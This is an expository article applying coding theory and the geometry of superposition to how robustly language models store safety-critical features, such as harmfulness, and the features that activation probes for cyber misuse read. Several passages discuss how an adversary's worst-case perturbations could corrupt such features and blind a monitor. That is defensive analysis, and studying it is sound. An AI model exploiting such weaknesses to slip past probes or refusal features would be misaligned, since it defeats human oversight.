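# What coding theory says about how robustly neural networks can store safety-critical features

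## What does it mean to store a feature, and why treat it as a code?

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list called its activations, and passes that to the next layer. We can picture a list of m activations as a point in m-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In a large language model, m is typically in the thousands, and each layer computes one such list for every token (a word or a piece of one).

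Researchers describe the content of these lists in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: the text is in French, the sentence mentions a dog, the request is harmful. On the usual hypothesis each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the strength of the feature is how far the activations extend along it. Word embeddings, the lists with which language models encode single words, supplied an early example. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, recall that the arrow for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives "queen", as it would if gender and royalty were two directions. Write wᵢ for the direction of feature i, an arrow of length 1, and fᵢ for its strength. The activations h of a layer that represents n features are then a weighted sum:

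h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

On any given input, nearly all of these strengths are zero. This is called sparsity, and k is the number of features active at once. Some features are very sparse. For example, language models can have features for people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when there are more features than dimensions by training small networks to compress n feature strengths into m numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks kept only the m most important features when features were active most of the time, but kept more than m when features were sparse, or rarely active. The directions for these sparse features were no longer all at right angles. For instance, five sparse features in a plane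 spread out as a regular pentagon.

In superposition, a layer represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Recoverability matters because even a plane contains any number of distinct directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a single decoding rule that recovers every feature in the set to within a stated error. Its definition also depends on the angles between directions, not on which features single neurons respond to. If two perpendicular features, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees in their plane, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular.

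### Reading a feature back

A readout, or decoder, is the rule that recovers a feature's value from the activations. The next layer of the network can act as one, and so can a tool that an outside observer attaches. A linear readout takes the inner product of the activations with some readout direction vᵢ: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Real activations also contain a remainder ξ that the features do not account for. Put the sum above into the readout, and Shi and colleagues get three terms:

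vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

The first term is the signal, the second is the cross-talk and the third is the noise. The cross-talk, or interference, is the part of one feature's readout that comes from other active features. Suppose the readout direction is the feature's own direction and has an overlap of magnitude 0.1 with each of four other features, all active at strength 1. If the overlaps are positive, the feature reads as 0.4 when it is absent. If they are negative, it reads as 0.6 when it is fully present.

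Sparsity keeps this cross-talk term small, because inactive features contribute nothing to it. A nonlinear readout can remove some of the rest. The common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it removes negative cross-talk on an absent feature. Subtracting a constant before the ReLU also removes small positive cross-talk, but it shrinks genuine signals by the same amount.

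### Features on which safety depends

A feature is safety-critical if safe behaviour or monitoring depends on it. One example is "this request is harmful". A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests needs some internal representation of harmfulness to trigger the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model classed the request as harmful. A model that lost the harmfulness feature could therefore fail to refuse harmful requests even if its refusal mechanism were intact.

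The other example is a feature that a monitor reads from outside the model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, and the simplest kind applies a threshold to the linear readout above. Google DeepMind has built probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work informed the probes now deployed in Gemini models. Such probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. The readout can also be nonlinear. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that updates a running memory at every token and outputs a harm score. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of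 harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that monitored the text. If the features that a probe reads are corrupted, the monitor stops working, even if the model's answers look unchanged.

### Two small cases

The networks of Elhage and colleagues often stored two features in a single dimension as opposites, with weights w₁ = +1 and w₂ = −1. If each feature is either on (1) or off (0), the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) reads out feature 1 and ReLU(−h) reads out feature 2. Both readouts are correct when neither feature is active (h = 0), when only feature 1 is active (h = +1), and when only feature 2 is active (h = −1). When both are active, their contributions cancel, so h is again 0 and both features read as absent.

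How much this matters depends on how often both features are active. If each is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p². At p = 1% that is one input in ten thousand, and by the formula of Shi and colleagues the readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. Storing only feature 1 would cause an error on one input in a hundred. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because h varies as much with the unwanted feature as with the wanted one.

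Three features can be stored in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that any two directions have an inner product of −1/2. When one feature is active at strength t, its own readout gives t and the other two give −t/2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so recovery is exact. When two are active at strength 1, their readouts each give 1/2 and the third gives −1, which the ReLU again turns into zero, so the output identifies the right pair but halves their strengths. When all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero. The state is then identical to the one with no feature active, and no readout of any kind can tell the two apart.

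If one of those three features were "this request is harmful", an input that also activated the other two would erase it, even with no noise in the system.

### The vocabulary of codes

Coding theory studies how to write messages so that they can be recovered after damage. A code is a set of permitted strings, called codewords, one for each message. The simplest useful code repeats a bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. A majority vote recovers the original bit if one of the three flips, but gives the wrong bit if two flip.

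This is because the two codewords differ in three places. The minimum distance of a code is the smallest number of places in which any two of its codewords differ. A received string that is less than half the minimum distance from the codeword that was sent is still closer to that codeword than to any other, so a decoder that picks the nearest codeword recovers it. Half the minimum distance is therefore the correction radius. The same argument works for points in space, with ordinary distance in place of the count of flipped bits.

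Both small cases fit this description. Without the pattern in which both features are active, the one-dimensional store has three codewords, −1, 0 and +1, with minimum distance 1 and correction radius 1/2. If the two features had a dimension each, their four patterns would sit at the corners of a unit square, also with minimum distance 1. Sharing a dimension therefore rules out one pattern but does not reduce the protection of the other three. In the triangle, the patterns with at most two features on give seven points, the centre and corners of a regular hexagon, with minimum distance 1. Adding the eighth pattern, with all three features on, reduces the minimum distance to zero.

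The triangle also shows that a correction radius is an upper limit, which a particular readout may not reach. Picking the nearest of the seven points corrects any disturbance shorter than 1/2. A readout that checks each feature separately tolerates less, because the reading for an active feature can be as low as 1/2 and the reading for an absent one as high as 0. The best common threshold is halfway between, at 1/4, so this readout withstands disturbances only up to 1/4.

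| Term in coding theory | Counterpart in a network | In the triangle, with at most two features on |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Which features are active, and how strongly | "1 and 3 on, 2 off" |
| Codeword | The activation state that this combination produces | The centre or a corner of the hexagon |
| Decoder | The readout: a probe or a later layer | Nearest point, or a threshold for each feature |
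| Minimum distance | Smallest distance between two states that a readout has to tell apart | 1 |
| Correction radius | Half of that; a decoder can in principle undo any smaller disturbance | 1/2 |
| Random error | Noise that ignores the code | A push in a random direction |
| Worst-case error | A perturbation of the same size, chosen by an adversary who knows the code | A push straight at the nearest other point |

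The last two rows matter a great deal for safety. If each bit of the threefold repetition flips independently one time in a hundred, the majority vote fails about three times in ten thousand, but an adversary who can flip any two bits makes it fail every time. The gap can be far wider in high-dimensional spaces, because a random disturbance spreads over all the dimensions. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, a random disturbance typically has about a hundredth of its length along any one feature direction, while an adversary can put all of it there. Whether real attacks work by exploiting the overlaps is a separate, empirical question.

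In the textbook setting, a telephone line carries one codeword at a time and the damage comes from outside. A layer instead adds up several arrows at once, so its codewords are sums, and part of the damage comes from the message itself. Compressed sensing, which recovers sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements, deals with sums of this kind. Elhage and colleagues treat their toy networks as weaker versions of its algorithms, limited to one linear map and a ReLU. Networks also compute with what they store. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from the premise that a network computing in superposition has to correct the small false activations that overlap produces, which makes the comparison with codes more than a metaphor.

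### Where the match is loose

An engineer designing a code for a noisy line chooses codewords that are far apart, whereas a network's directions result from training. Training can still produce something like a code. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks, most of them with a single hidden layer, to evaluate logical formulas, and then examined the signs of the weights. To compute "a and b", a network sent both inputs to the same set of neurons, each of which computed roughly ReLU(a + b − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are on. That set of neurons was the code for the feature "a and b". Different features had overlapping sets, which caused interference. The pattern emerged gradually during training from random initial weights. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for such sets and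 accuracy broke down.

In the toy networks, at least, training lowers the average error rather than maximising the minimum distance. If each of the triangle's three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three are active together on one input in a million, so their collision adds almost nothing to the average error. Tolerating that collision is sensible when inputs are random, but not when somebody can choose them. This is probably the most serious reason to doubt that a network would protect a safety-critical feature by default.

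Researchers also have no list of the true features in a trained language model. They can analyse toy networks exactly because they put the features in themselves, but in a language model they have to estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate model that learns a set of directions and computes a strength for each one from a layer's activations. It then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results. Training favours accurate rebuilding and keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers take the learned directions as estimates of the features.

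The estimates may be unreliable. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. An SAE can also score well while splitting one of the network's features into several. These errors carry over to any minimum distance calculated from the directions. A feature also may not be a single direction. Some quantities in language models vary along curves, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each of several sets of prompts, as the difference between the mean activations on prompts that call for refusal and on benign ones.

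Activations are real numbers, and with unlimited precision a single number could hold any amount of information. Counting arguments therefore require limits on range and resolution. If every entry lies between −R and R, and a readout can distinguish values at least δ apart, then m entries allow at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states. For the pair of features in one dimension, R = 1 and δ = 1 give three states for four patterns, so a collision was unavoidable. With a spacing of 2/3, all four patterns fit, at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. However, the correction radius falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and one of the two features now needs a readout that goes up, down and up again, which a single ReLU cannot provide.

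Real-valued activations also make it unclear what counts as a codeword. A feature can be active at strength 0.50, 0.51 or anything in between, so the minimum distance over all possible states is zero. Minimum distance becomes useful only after someone decides which states a readout must separate, such as "clearly harmful" and "harmless", and accepts a grey zone between them. That decision is difficult for cyber misuse because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts closely resemble the ordinary requests of people who defend computer systems.

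## How many feature directions fit at a given level of interference?

Both interference and the distance between activation states depend on the angles between feature directions. The overlap of two directions is the inner product of their unit vectors, which is 0 if they are at a right angle, 1 if they coincide, and −1 if they are opposite. The coherence of a set of directions is the largest absolute overlap between any two of them. So we can ask how many directions fit into m dimensions with coherence at most some tolerance e.

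The number of directions that fit rises steeply with e. For m = 4096, the width of the language model Qwen3-8B, exactly 4,096 directions fit at e = 0 and at least 390 million fit at e = 0.1.

### Zero overlap, and no positive overlap

At most m mutually orthogonal directions fit in m dimensions, because orthogonal directions are linearly independent. With a ReLU readout, the directions only need to avoid positive overlaps with one another, because only positive overlaps cause errors when a single feature is active. Robert Rankin showed in 1955 that at most 2m directions can meet this condition. To prove this, we pick one direction u and subtract from every other direction its component along u. The inner product of any two others, v and w, changes from v·w to v·w − (v·u)(w·u). Both v·u and w·u are zero or negative, so their product is zero or positive, and the new inner product is still not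 positive. The only direction this step can reduce to zero is −u. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two directions, so repeating it shows that m dimensions hold at most 2m directions.

The m axes and their opposites reach this limit. They form the antipodal pairs that Elhage and colleagues often found in their toy networks. A ReLU with no added constant can read at most this many features exactly, one at a time, which is 8,192 in our example. A regular pentagon has five directions in a plane, one more than Rankin's limit of four, so some of its overlaps must be positive. Neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31, and the network has to subtract a constant before the ReLU to remove that cross-talk.

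The number of directions that can all have strongly negative overlaps with one another is also limited. Suppose n unit-length directions each overlap with every other by −c or less, where c is positive. The squared length of their sum is n plus n(n−1) overlaps, so it is at most n − n(n−1)c. A squared length cannot be negative, so n ≤ 1 + 1/c, in any number of dimensions. At c = 0.1, n is at most eleven. The features in a large layer therefore cannot all push one another's readings well below zero.

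### The Welch bound

With more than 2m directions, some overlaps must be positive. In 1974, Lloyd Welch worked out how small the largest overlap can be for signals that share a channel. The derivation needs only two facts about a matrix.

Let G be the n × n table of all inner products, with wᵢ·wⱼ in row i and column j. Every arrow has length 1, so the diagonal consists of ones and its sum, the trace, is n. The arrows also live in m dimensions, so G has rank at most m, which means that at most m of its eigenvalues differ from zero. These eigenvalues are never negative, and they add up to the trace, n. Their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries of G. Now m numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, here to n/m. This gives

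Σᵢ,ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ m (n/m)² = n²/m.

The diagonal accounts for n of this total. The other n(n−1) entries share the remaining n²/m − n, so the mean squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

The largest overlap is at least the root-mean-square overlap, so the coherence is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is the Welch bound.

The mean squared overlap reaches its floor exactly when all m eigenvalues equal n/m. Mathematicians call such a set of unit arrows a tight frame. The squared components of its arrows along any line through the origin add up to the same total. The coherence reaches its floor only if the arrows form a tight frame and all overlaps have the same size. The triangle from the toy networks meets both conditions, with every overlap at −1/2 and a Welch bound of 1/2. The pentagon is a tight frame, but its overlaps differ in size, at 0.31 and −0.81. Their root mean square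 is 0.61, the floor for five directions in a plane, but the coherence is 0.81.

Sets that meet both conditions, called equiangular tight frames, can contain at most m(m+1)/2 directions. This is because the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ are linearly independent in such a set, and the space of symmetric m × m matrices has m(m+1)/2 dimensions. For m = 4096, the limit is about 8.4 million directions.

For n = 1,000,000 features in m = 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0156. At that level, one active feature would disturb the reading of another by about 1.6% of the active feature's strength. The bound hardly depends on the number of features. It is 0.011 for 8,192 features and never exceeds 1/√m = 0.015625, however many are added. Once n is several times m, the Welch bound is therefore of little use for estimating how many directions fit.

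At a width of m = 4096, a designer can almost exactly reach the lower bound on coherence, the largest absolute overlap between any two directions. When m is a power of 4, as 4096 is, Kerdock codes give m/2 + 1 orthonormal bases such that any two directions from different bases have an overlap of ±1/√m. That makes 8,392,704 directions with a coherence of 1/64. A million directions drawn at random would have nearly the same mean squared overlap, but their coherence would be about 0.11, seven times as high.

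### Exponentially many directions at a fixed tolerance

In a high-dimensional space, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. A random direction typically overlaps with a fixed one by about 1/√m, or 1/64 in our example, so an overlap of 0.1 is 6.4 times the typical size and very rare. The share of directions that overlap with a given one by more than e is at most exp(−me²/2), or 2 exp(−me²/2) if we also count overlaps below −e.

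We can therefore choose directions one after another. The first choice rules out all directions that overlap with it too much, which is a share of at most 2 exp(−me²/2). We choose the second anywhere in what remains, and so on. After n choices, the ruled-out share is at most 2n exp(−me²/2), and as long as this is below 1, there is room for another direction. So the procedure reaches at least

n = ½ exp(me²/2).

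With m = 4096 and e = 0.1, the exponent is 20.48 and n is about 3.9 × 10⁸. Calculating the ruled-out share more exactly raises the count to about seven billion. Adding features takes relatively few extra dimensions. At a tolerance of 0.1, a million directions need about 2,900 dimensions, and a billion need about 4,300.

| Condition on the overlaps, m = 4096 | Directions that fit | Argument |
|---|---|---|
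| All exactly zero | 4,096 | Linear independence |
| None positive | 8,192 | Rankin |
| None larger than 1/64 in size | At least 8.39 million | Kerdock codes |
| None larger than 0.1 in size | At least 3.9 × 10⁸ | Choosing one at a time |
| None larger than 0.2 in size | At least 2 × 10³⁵ | Choosing one at a time |

Nobody runs such a search when training a network, so we also need to know how many random directions fit. A set of n random directions contains about n²/2 pairs, and each pair exceeds the tolerance with probability at most 2 exp(−me²/2). The expected number of pairs that exceed it therefore stays below one up to about n = exp(me²/4), which is 28,000 in our example. This exponent is half the earlier one. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) derives the same halving when counting how many artificial faces a recognition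 system could tell apart.

We can recover the full exponent by deleting one direction from each pair that interferes too much. If we draw 390 million directions at random, we expect at most 195 million such pairs, so deletion leaves at least 195 million directions on average, with every remaining pair within the tolerance. Something similar might happen in training, which starts from random weights. It would only have to separate the rare pairs that interfere too much, and could leave the other directions where they are.

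### How close is this to the maximum?

Noga Alon proved an upper bound of nearly the same form. For tolerances between roughly 1/√m and 1/2, he showed that

n ≤ exp(C m e² ln(1/e)),

where C is a constant. The proof extends Welch's idea. Raise every entry of G to the power p. The diagonal entries are still 1, but the others shrink to at most eᵖ. The rank grows, though to no more than the binomial coefficient C(m+p−1, p), which counts the products of p coordinates. If p is large enough to bring eᵖ down to about 1/√n, the calculation with trace and rank gives n ≤ 2 C(m+p−1, p), and taking logarithms leads to Alon's bound. The exponents of the lower and the upper bound thus differ by a constant and by the slowly growing factor ln(1/e). No design, however clever, can escape the dependence on me².

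The constant matters a lot at realistic sizes. For m = 4096 and e = 0.1, this argument gives an upper limit of about 10²²⁰. Coding theorists have proved much better bounds for spherical codes, which are sets of points on a sphere whose inner products do not exceed a given value. Kabatianskii and Levenshtein published the standard upper bound in 1978. For small e, its exponent is about (me²/4)(1 + ln(4/e²)), so it contains the same logarithmic factor as Alon's.

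That bound stood for 48 years. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* lowered the exponent for every fixed inner product between 0 and 1, with a proof that an internal OpenAI model found. Both bounds use Philippe Delsarte's method, which limits the size of a code using the values of a polynomial that is zero or negative at every inner product the code permits and meets certain positivity conditions. In October, Salmon (2026) worked out the best exponent any such polynomial can give in *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*.

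At an inner product of 0.1, the best possible Delsarte bound is only slightly tighter than the 1978 bound. Salmon's table lists the code's growth rate per dimension, in natural logarithms, as at most 0.017595 under the 1978 bound and 0.017589 under the best Delsarte bound. Codes with a rate of 0.005025 are known to exist. Multiplied by 4,096 dimensions, these rates give upper exponents of 72.07 and 72.04 and a lower exponent of 20.6. At an inner product of 0.5, the best Delsarte bound lowers the upper exponent by 12. Since Salmon has found the exact limit of Delsarte's method, narrowing the gap at 0.1 further requires either a different kind of proof or better codes.

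These rates describe the limit of very large m, and the factors they leave out can be huge. For example, the kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size, or equivalently the largest number of directions with no pairwise inner product above 1/2. Extrapolating the best upper rate to 48 dimensions gives about 540,000 directions, but a known lattice has 52,416,000 (*Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, 2026). So e⁷² is not a proven upper limit for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The exact kissing number is known only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, and the same paper raised the best known lower bounds in thirteen other dimensions in November 2026.

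For neural networks the gap hardly matters, because even the guaranteed number is thousands of times the number of features in any dictionary discussed below. The tighter limit comes from combinations of features. Small pairwise overlaps can add up when several features are active at once, and they do not guarantee that different sums of directions stay apart. *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Laarhoven, 2026) studies the stricter requirement that every sum or difference of two to k distinct directions must be longer than 1. On/off patterns that differ in at most k features then stay at least a distance of 1 apart. The number of directions still grows exponentially with m, but for large k the exponent shrinks roughly in proportion to (log k)/k.

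An associative memory retrieves a stored pattern from a damaged copy, and the number of patterns it can store depends heavily on the readout. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) notes that a classical Hopfield network can store a number of patterns only proportional to its width, while modern versions can store exponentially many. In the classical network, small overlaps with all the stored patterns add up in every update. The modern versions weight each pattern by the exponential of its overlap with the query, so patterns with small overlaps contribute almost nothing.

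### Trained directions compared with random ones

There is plenty of room for features, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tests whether trained networks use it well by comparing 40 released matrices with the Welch floor. Of these, 24 hold the feature directions of sparse autoencoders, and the other 16 are weight matrices from LFM2.5-350M, a language model that combines convolutions with attention. The matrices have widths from 576 to 4,096 and between 4.5 and 85 directions per dimension.

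For each matrix, they calculated the lowest mean squared cross-talk that any linear readout could achieve and divided it by the floor. The readout directions may differ from the feature directions, but each readout has to return its own feature at full strength. Under that condition, the floor is the same as before, because the table of all readings still has rank at most m and trace n. Without the condition, the comparison would mean little, because halving the readout would halve the cross-talk. For example, Shi and colleagues consider a tight frame whose features vary independently and equally. The best unconstrained linear readout then has a squared error n/m times lower than the readout along the feature directions, but it achieves this by returning each feature at only m/n of its strength.

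| Directions | Mean squared cross-talk, relative to the floor |
|---|---|
| Random, in seven matching shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model, ten layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| All 40 released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

Random directions come very close to the minimum typical cross-talk because they cover the space evenly, which is all a tight frame needs. Coming close to the minimum therefore doesn't show that a trained network learned a good arrangement, although researchers have sometimes concluded that it does. All 40 released matrices are slightly worse than random directions of the same shape. Even the highest ratio, from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, means that typical cross-talk is only about 10% above the minimum.

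Borobia and colleagues trace the excess to one quantity, which they call leverage. If W is the matrix with the feature directions as its columns, the leverage of feature i is

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ.

A feature's leverage, hᵢ, lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all features add up to m, the number of dimensions, so we can think of it as the feature's share of a dimension. Leverage is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for each feature in an antipodal pair, 2/3 in the triangle and 2/5 in the pentagon. With the best linear readout, the squared cross-talk on feature i, summed over all other features, is 1/hᵢ − 1. Leverage is low where many directions lie in the same part of the space.

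The average leverage is always m/n, but the average of 1/hᵢ is lowest when all leverages are equal. With 16 features per dimension and equal leverages of 1/16, every feature has a total squared cross-talk of 15. If half of the features instead have leverage 1/12 and the other half 1/24, the average leverage is still 1/16, but the totals become 11 and 23. They average 17, which is 13% above the minimum of 15. The paper proves that this unevenness, or leverage dispersion, accounts for the entire excess.

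The unevenness seems to reflect what the model has learned rather than SAE training alone, although only one pair of models supports this conclusion. EleutherAI released one set of SAEs trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and another trained on a copy with random weights, using the same recipe, data and ten layers. The SAEs for the random copy were close to the floor, and those for the trained model had a higher ratio in every layer. The number of directions in the SAE made little difference. In the 160-million-parameter model Pythia-160m, the ratio stayed near 1.07 as the number of directions per dimension rose from 5 to 85. The layer mattered more, and the three sets of Qwen SAEs were furthest from the floor in the middle of the network.

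The average interference across all features can be as low as possible even when some features are impossible to tell apart. For example, 16 copies of the same orthonormal basis form a tight frame, so their average interference is exactly at the floor. But each direction occurs 16 times, so no readout can tell which of the 16 features is active. Borobia and colleagues construct this example with any number of copies. A safety-critical feature could therefore share its direction with an unrelated one in a layer with the lowest possible average. To judge a particular feature, we would have to know its leverage and its largest overlaps with other features.

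### When the worst feature becomes unreadable

Leverage also limits how reliably a single feature can be read. Suppose a readout detects a feature by checking whether one linear reading exceeds a threshold, and it must be right for every pattern with up to s active features. No such readout can work once some weighted average of activation states with the feature on equals a weighted average of states with it off. In the triangle, this happens at s = 3, because the state with all three features active is the same as the state with none active.

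From the leverages, Borobia and colleagues calculated a number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to be unreadable in this sense. This number was between 13 and 45 for the 40 released matrices, and in every case it was 4 to 40 lower than for a matrix of random directions with the same shape. The result applies to the worst feature under the worst pattern of active features. That pattern may never occur in ordinary text, and a nonlinear readout might still succeed. The result also follows from the same leverages as the ratio above, so the two are not independent evidence. Still, an adversary is not limited to ordinary text, and the result shows that features in crowded parts of the space are most at risk.

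The training objective can matter far more than anything in the released matrices. The same paper describes 400 small networks trained to store and recover on/off features. Some minimised the squared error, as is usual, and others the fourth power of the error, which penalises rare large errors much more heavily. With 400 features in 200 dimensions, the worst feature remained readable with up to 8 features active after fourth-power training, and with up to 6 in a random code. After squared-error training, it was readable only when no other feature was active. Squared-error training had left some features with much shorter arrows than others, and the networks' cross-talk was 19 to 32 times the floor.

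This fits the concern that training for a low average error neglects rare collisions, and it suggests that a different loss could reduce the problem. The improvement came from moving the feature directions, since training only the readout on a fixed random code did not help the worst feature. However, the advantage of fourth-power training over a random code shrank as the networks grew. By a finer version of the same measure, it was 42% at a width of 50 and 18% at a width of 400, so it may be small or absent in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

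### Overlaps in the output layer of language models

SAE directions are only estimates of a model's features, but the directions in a language model's output layer don't have to be estimated. This layer (the head) contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the model scores each possible next token by the inner product of that token's vector with its activations. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats the tokens as features and measures the overlaps between their vectors in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with models ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model represents more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions.

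The mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the width, as the Welch floor does when n is much larger than m. The paper argues that this explains part of why larger models perform better. The squared error on an absent feature is the square of its overlap with the active one, so the average error should also fall in proportion to 1/m. A fit to the losses of the real models, after subtracting a constant for the unpredictability of text, gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1.

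The fit supports the idea that interference contributes to the loss. It does not show that training found a good arrangement of the tokens, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Tokens are also a different kind of feature from "this request is harmful", which a model has to compute from a whole passage.

In the same study, Liu and colleagues gave the features in toy networks different frequencies, much as words have in natural language, and adjusted the training so that the networks represented all of them. The features split into two groups. The more common ones got longer arrows and a mean squared overlap close to the Welch floor. This group contained up to about m²/2 features, close to the maximum size of an equiangular tight frame. The rarer ones got shorter arrows and larger overlaps. During training, the common features moved from a random arrangement to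 one much closer to an equiangular tight frame.

If the same is true of language models' internal features, the protection of a feature depends on how often it occurred in training. A feature such as "this request seeks help with a nerve agent" would then have little protection despite its importance, because it is very rare in ordinary text. The layer has room to keep such a feature well away from all the others, but doing so would reduce the training loss very little.

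## How many features can be active at once and still be read?

Different sets of active features can produce the same activations even when all pairwise overlaps are small. For example, eleven directions that all overlap by −0.1 add up to zero. If we reverse directions 6 to 11, their sum becomes equal to the sum of directions 1 to 5. Every overlap still has magnitude 0.1, so any two directions are within six degrees of a right angle. But an input that activates features 1 to 5 produces the same activations as one that activates features 6 to 11, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

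Suppose two on/off patterns differ in s features. The difference between their activation states is a sum of s directions, some with a minus sign. Its squared length is s plus the sum of s(s − 1) signed overlaps. With coherence μ, no overlap is larger than μ in size, so the squared length is at least s(1 − (s − 1)μ). Two different patterns can produce the same activation state only if s is at least 1 + 1/μ, which is eleven for μ = 0.1. Patterns with up to k active features can differ in as many as 2k features, so coherence alone guarantees different activation states only for k up to about 1/(2μ).

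### Codes whose words add up

The same problem arose in document retrieval with punched cards. *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes* (Kautz and Singleton, 1964) considers files with one card per document and m notch positions along each card's edge. Each subject term has its own pattern of notches, and a card carries the superimposed patterns of all its terms. To search for a term, a user raises small bars under the stack at the positions in the term's pattern. Cards with notches at all those positions stay put, and the others rise. The search returns a card without the term, a "false drop", if the patterns of the card's own terms together include every notch in the searched term's pattern.

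Kautz and Singleton called a code uniquely decipherable of order k if different sets of up to k terms always produce different cards. They called it zero-false-drop of order k if no k patterns together cover another pattern. Unique decipherability is enough for a decoder that examines the whole card, while a zero-false-drop code also lets a decoder check one term at a time, as a probe does with features. For notched cards the two conditions are almost equivalent. A zero-false-drop code of order k is also uniquely decipherable of order k, and a uniquely decipherable code of order k is zero-false-drop of order k − 1.

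If every pattern has at least w notches and no two patterns share more than λ, then k other patterns cover at most kλ of a pattern's notches. The code has no false drops as long as kλ is less than w, so the ratio λ/w plays the role of coherence. Kautz and Singleton built such codes from ordinary error-correcting codes. One of their codes has 64 blocks of 64 positions, and each pattern has one notch per block. Each pattern comes from a polynomial of degree at most 3 over a field with 64 elements, and the polynomial's 64 values determine where the notches go. Two distinct polynomials of this kind agree in at most three places, so their patterns share at most three notches. The code has about 16.8 million patterns on 4,096 positions, with no false drops for up to 21 terms per card.

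The rate of such a code is log n divided by m. Kautz and Singleton placed the best possible rate between the orders 1/k² and 1/k, as Füredi (1996) recalls in *On r-Cover-free Families*. Füredi proves that the best possible rate is at most (4 log k + c)/k² for some constant c. The number of positions, m, therefore has to grow almost as fast as k² log n, whatever decoder is used.

A layer can do better than notches because it adds real numbers, so two ones in the same place add up to 2, while two notches look like one. In *Superimposed Codes in R^n*, Ericson and Györfi (1988) studied a channel shared by n users, each with a signal of length 1. At most k users transmit at once, and the receiver gets the sum of their signals. Any two different sets of up to k signals must have sums at least a distance d apart, where d can be at most 1 because a single signal is at distance 1 from silence. If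 we replace users with features, d is the minimum distance between the sums for different on/off patterns.

Their upper bound compares volumes. Every sum of up to k arrows of length 1 lies within a distance k of the origin. If the sums are at least d apart, balls of radius d/2 around them do not overlap, and all these balls fit into one of radius k + d/2. This gives

number of patterns ≤ (1 + 2k/d)ᵐ.

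For large k the rate is then at most about (log k)/k. Ericson and Györfi drew signals with random entries of ±1/√m and showed that codes with a rate of about (log k)/(4k) exist. Later work halved the upper bound, using the fact that most sums of k arrows lie within about √k of their average. So, apart from logarithmic factors, m has to grow only in proportion to k, whereas for notched cards it has to grow almost in proportion to k².

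For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the lower rate corresponds to about 450 active features at a minimum distance of 1. The rate describes very long codes, so 450 is a rough guide. The volume argument with the smaller ball rules out 2,800 active features.

### Recovering sparse strengths by optimisation

Nobody could compare the activations with every sum of 450 directions out of a million. Compressed sensing offers decoders that a computer can run, and it also handles features of varying strength. Its central condition comes from Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*. For a list of strengths f with at most s nonzero entries, they require

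(1 − δₛ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖f‖²,

where ‖·‖ stands for length. The smallest δₛ that works for all such lists is the restricted isometry constant. If it is small, any s of the directions behave almost as if they were at right angles, even though all n together cannot.

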